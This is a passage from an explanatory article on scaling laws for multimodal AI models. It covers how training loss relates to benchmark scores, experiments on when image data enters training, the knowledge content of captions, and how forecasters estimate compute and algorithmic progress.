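The fit was closest for reading text in images (0.98) and for charts and documents (0.97). It was looser for detailed photographs of real scenes (0.93) and loosest for general questions about pictures (0.88). Zhang's team think general questions depend more on reasoning and following instructions, which the training loss may not capture. In one of those tests, the only valid answers are "yes" and "no", and small models often fail to give either.

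The fit is less precise than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because the checkpoints range from tiny models at the start of training to large ones at the end. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the curve still misses by about 2 points on average, which is enough to hide the difference between two similar training recipes. The curve's maximum, Pmax, is also partly an assumption. Scores generally stayed below 60 percent and the fits tended to give a low Pmax, so the team required it to be at least 80. The team also tested the fit on held-out checkpoints, but chose them at random, so they could come from the same training runs as the checkpoints used in the fit. The test therefore doesn't show how well the curve would predict an entirely new model.

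### Lower caption loss without better answers

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (November 2026) gives the clearest evidence against relying on a single loss. The researchers trained models on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens, a little under half of them from captioned images, and varied only the point at which the captioned images entered training. The schedules ranged from mixing text and captioned images from the first step to training on all the text first and then on captioned images alone.

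Their scaling law has a base term, which depends on how much of each kind of data the model has processed, and a shift term, which depends on how heavily later training concentrates on captions. With a fixed budget, the base term is the same for every schedule, so any difference in loss between schedules must come from the shift term, which lowers caption loss and raises text loss. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a passage. MME and GQA test models with questions about pictures, and DocVQA uses questions about scanned documents.

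| Share of captions once images enter | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (%) | MME (%) | GQA (%) | DocVQA perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (from the start) | 0.966 | 3.03 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 | 3.10 |
| 48% | 0.960 | 3.04 | 48.0 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 2.91 |
| 63% | 0.930 | 3.08 | 47.0 | 71.2 | 41.6 | 2.94 |
| 78% | 0.903 | 3.16 | 45.7 | 70.9 | 41.6 | 2.67 |
| 100% (after all the text) | 0.871 | 5.85 | 31.4 | 68.4 | 42.1 | 2.80 |

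Later fusion lowered caption loss by about 10 percent, but MME and GQA scores did not improve accordingly. HellaSwag scores, however, fell steadily as text loss rose. The researchers conclude that developers should mix images in from the start, since waiting reduces language ability and brings no clear gain on vision tests. They also found that later fusion's advantage in caption loss shrinks in larger models, from 0.159 nats at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion.

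The vision tests seem to work, since the models scored higher with the picture than without it. The models had not learned to follow instructions, so for MME and GQA the researchers combined each question with each possible answer to form a statement, then checked which statement the model gave the highest probability.

The evidence that caption loss doesn't matter is weaker. There were six schedules at each size, and with six points a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.89 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The correlations between text loss and HellaSwag pass that threshold (−0.94 and −1.00), but none of those between caption loss and the vision tests do. With so few points, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. In the larger models, DocVQA tended to improve as caption loss fell, with a correlation of 0.80, though the smaller models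 showed no such pattern.

This is likely because answering a question about a picture takes both vision and language, so a gain in one cancels a loss in the other. Two runs of different sizes fit this explanation. The smaller model with the latest fusion had a caption loss of 0.990, close to the 0.966 of the larger model trained on images from the start. But the smaller model's text loss was more than twice as high, and it scored 67.7 percent on MME, compared with 70.6 percent for the larger model. Its DocVQA perplexity was also higher, at 3.95 compared with 3.10. The larger model may have other advantages, but someone who knew only the caption losses would have expected nearly equal scores.

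### What the pictures' descriptions contain

Zou and colleagues argue that multimodal progress depends on how much knowledge each training example contains, not on the amount of data or the variety of tasks. Their evidence on task variety is the experiment in which replacing questions with captions hardly changed the average score. To test the role of knowledge directly, they trained models of the same size on 50 billion tokens and replaced the ordinary captions with descriptions that compare two related pictures and point out differences. The average score rose from 59.3 to 60.2 percent on nine general vision tests and from 49.6 to 52.8 percent on three text tests.

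Zou's team used a language model to count the objects, attributes, relations and other facts in each example. The new examples had an average of 32, up from 22 in the old ones. But each new example covers two pictures, so the count per picture probably fell. The team also tried to add knowledge with long texts that link three or more pictures, but the vision average for that version dropped to 57.2. The team suggests that these texts matched the pictures less precisely. If so, the amount of knowledge in the text is not enough to predict the result.

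The gain of about one point on vision tests is also no larger than differences the same paper treats as negligible when comparing task formats. And the claim about data volume rests mainly on the token counts of Alibaba's models, since Zou's team did not set out to vary volume. Their two experiments do allow a rough comparison, because both appear to include the same standard mixture. It scored 60.2 percent after 100 billion training tokens in the first experiment and 59.3 percent after 50 billion in the second. Doubling the training tokens therefore seems to have helped about as much as the richer captions did.

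### Do the three studies conflict?

The three studies changed different things at different stages of training. Zhang's team fine-tuned pretrained language models, and loss fell because the models were larger or had trained for longer on the same examples. The fusion experiments kept the amounts of data fixed during pretraining and changed only the order, so one loss fell while another rose. Zou's team changed what the descriptions contained and did not compare losses.

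The first two studies agree about which test scores follow the loss. MME and GQA scores did not track caption loss in the fusion experiments, and both tests belong to the group with the loosest fit in Zhang's study. DocVQA belongs to a group with a close fit. In the fusion experiments, scores also generally improved when model size increased and both losses fell together. Loss is therefore a fairly good guide to how scores change when a developer scales up one recipe, but a poor guide to which of two recipes is better. This is a problem for forecasts over several years, because developers will change their recipes in that time.

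Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that language ability matters. They fitted a second formula that leaves out the loss and predicts the multimodal score from three things:

score = F × (language score) − G/N^δ − H/D^ζ

The language score combines the original model's results on tests of common sense, reasoning and inference, and D here is the amount of fine-tuning data. The language score had the most influence. Two 7-billion-parameter models could differ clearly after the same fine-tuning if one had been better at language beforehand. Based on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the formula predicted the scores of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to within 0.8 to 1.6 points. A forecaster may therefore learn more about a model's skill with pictures from its text results than from its caption loss.

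Average text loss can also fail to reflect a gain in ability. Wu's models learned spatial reasoning from images, but their text loss barely changed.

### From test scores to useful work

Zou's team, most of whom work at the phone maker vivo, also tested their models on tasks closer to the company's products. Writing new questions from captions had hardly changed the average on general vision tests, but it lowered the score on a company test of understanding phone screens from 38.1 to 28.0. The richer captions raised the phone-screen score from 28.1 to 46.3, while the general average moved by only one point.

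These are only tests, and individual results can be noisy, but they show how a forecast could be right about the average benchmark score and wrong about a particular use. The problem is probably worse for images than for text, because the skills involved differ so much from one another. A model can name objects in photographs well and still be unable to find the right button on a screen.

### Deriving ability from the loss itself

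Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses the Chinchilla law instead of benchmarks to estimate how much compute a model would need to write text that a judge could not tell from a person's. Epoch reasons that a model able to write a convincing scientific paper could presumably do the thinking that goes into one. It intends the estimate as an upper limit on the compute needed for such work, since a model might be able to do the work before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's.

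The link to loss comes from information theory. If the irreducible loss, E, is the true unpredictability of human text, then L − E is the average evidence per token, in nats, that an ideal judge gains about whether a text came from a model. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. The number of tokens the judge has to read is therefore about

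2.2/(L − E)

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 nats per token above the lowest possible loss, so an ideal judge would need about 14 tokens to tell its text from human text. People are far less perceptive, so the method multiplies this number by a factor to estimate how many tokens a human judge would need.

Small differences in the exponents or in the judge's skill change the compute estimate greatly, because loss falls very slowly with compute. Suppose the text is 10,000 tokens long and a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal one. The loss would then have to come within 0.011 nats of the floor. The corrected formula puts the compute at about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP, while Hoffmann's original fit gives about 1.5 × 10^32, or about 90 times as much. If the human judge needs only 10 times as many tokens as an ideal one, the corrected estimate rises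 about 8,000-fold.

Average loss also gives little weight to rare mistakes. A single wrong step can ruin a proof while adding almost nothing to the average loss over thousands of tokens. The method is harder to apply to images because squared denoising error does not measure evidence in nats. Estimating how many pictures a judge would have to see would require a separate conversion.

### Counting better methods as extra compute

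Scaling laws also let forecasters express improvements in training methods as reductions in the compute needed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies N and D in the Chinchilla formula by factors that grow exponentially with a model's year of publication. These factors represent how much more developers get from the same parameters and tokens as methods improve. The paper fits the modified formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their perplexity on Wikipedia articles and another standard text collection.

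Ho's team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic improvements from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold in that period, so it contributed more than better algorithms did. The team warns that it never directly observed a saving as large as 22,000-fold, and that many improvements help only at certain scales.

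The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, which only divides the compute budget better, is one such improvement. Ho and colleagues calculated how much less compute a developer following Chinchilla's rule would need to match the best loss available under Kaplan's. The saving was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, from 2019, and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It grows with scale because the two rules recommend increasingly different models. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, a factor of 4 equals 16 months of progress.

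Ho's factor of 4 may be too high. For a model with PaLM's size and its ratio of about 1.44 training tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's published constants give a saving of about 3.6 times, but the corrected constants give only about 1.7 times, or six months of progress.

A similar correction for multimodal models would probably help less. Even after a thousandfold increase in compute, using the wrong text exponent for a sparse model would waste only about 14 to 30 percent of the budget. Avoiding that waste would be like having 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute.

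Ho's method is also limited because it measures progress only by how well models predict text, and this matters more as developers add images. A developer who spends a quarter of the budget on images will usually get a higher text loss than one who spends it all on text, so the method would record a decline even if the model had learned to read charts. The method also can't separate better data from better algorithms, so it would count a gain from richer captions as algorithmic progress.

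### Why recent forecasts use other measures

The Chinchilla law describes pretraining, which now accounts for less of the difference in ability between models than it once did. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The Chinchilla formula doesn't apply to this stage because there is no fixed text to predict. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more compute per answer and can raise scores without changing pretraining loss. Ho and colleagues excluded such gains from their estimate, though they acknowledge that these can be large in programming and mathematics.

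Forecasters who rank models' ability by training compute can get the order wrong. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and, about six months later, GPT-5. GPT-5 was more capable, though OpenAI reportedly used less compute to train it than it had for GPT-4.5.

The capacity to run models is also growing quickly, and a forecast that tracks only training runs would miss this growth. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6-fold.

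The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, therefore relies on more direct signs of ability. It bases its timelines on the length of the tasks that models can complete (measured by how long a skilled person would take), how much AI speeds up programmers, and developers' revenue. With these measures, forecasters don't have to infer loss from compute, and they rely much less on inferring ability from loss. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and task length is measured mostly on software work, so it is weak evidence of how well a model understands video.

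Another reason to use other measures is that, as of October 2026, there seemed to be no public estimate of the training compute of that year's closed frontier models. Chen's team could estimate a figure for Kimi K2.5 because its developer had published the model. For closed models, forecasters have to work from indirect figures such as spending. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this total doesn't show how much went into any one training run.

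### What each view would change in a forecast

Scaling laws are still useful for estimating the size, data needs and running costs of future models. The three views of multimodal training imply different estimates. The table uses the dense-model exponents of Shukor's and Tong's teams for the first two views and Khandelwal's sparse-model law for the third. The last row assumes 0.3 multimodal tokens for each text token.

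| Forecast input | Nearly the same law as text | A separate balance for each kind of data | Extra terms for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in best model size with 1,000 times the compute | 38 times | 26 times for text, 13 times for images | 32 times for text |
| Growth in best number of tokens | 26 times | 39 times for text, 78 times for images | 32 times for text |
| Extra compute needed to match a text-only model's text loss | About 30% | About 30%, plus the cost of a compromise on model size | About 64% |

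Under the first view, a forecaster can keep one curve for each loss and one rule for dividing compute, and mainly has to correct for the compute used on image tokens. If those tokens neither help nor harm text, 30 percent extra compute is equivalent to about three months of algorithmic progress at Ho's rate.

If each kind of data has its own best balance between model size and data, the forecast needs separate figures for text and images, and the amount of image data needed grows faster than the amount of text. Still, a compromise on model size may waste little compute. By the corrected text formula, a model half or twice the best size wastes only about a sixth of its compute, and the gap between the best sizes for text and for images grows slowly. If developers chose a smaller model to suit the images, the larger change would be in the cost of running it.

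The third view mainly changes how much of the compute counts towards text. The penalty at this mixture equals nearly six months of progress with Khandelwal's coefficients and about two months with Wu's more favourable result. Whether images can delay a shortage of text would also depend on the interaction terms. To use these terms, a forecaster has to know how much of each kind of data went into a model and how often the developer repeated it. Companies disclose this even less often than they disclose compute.
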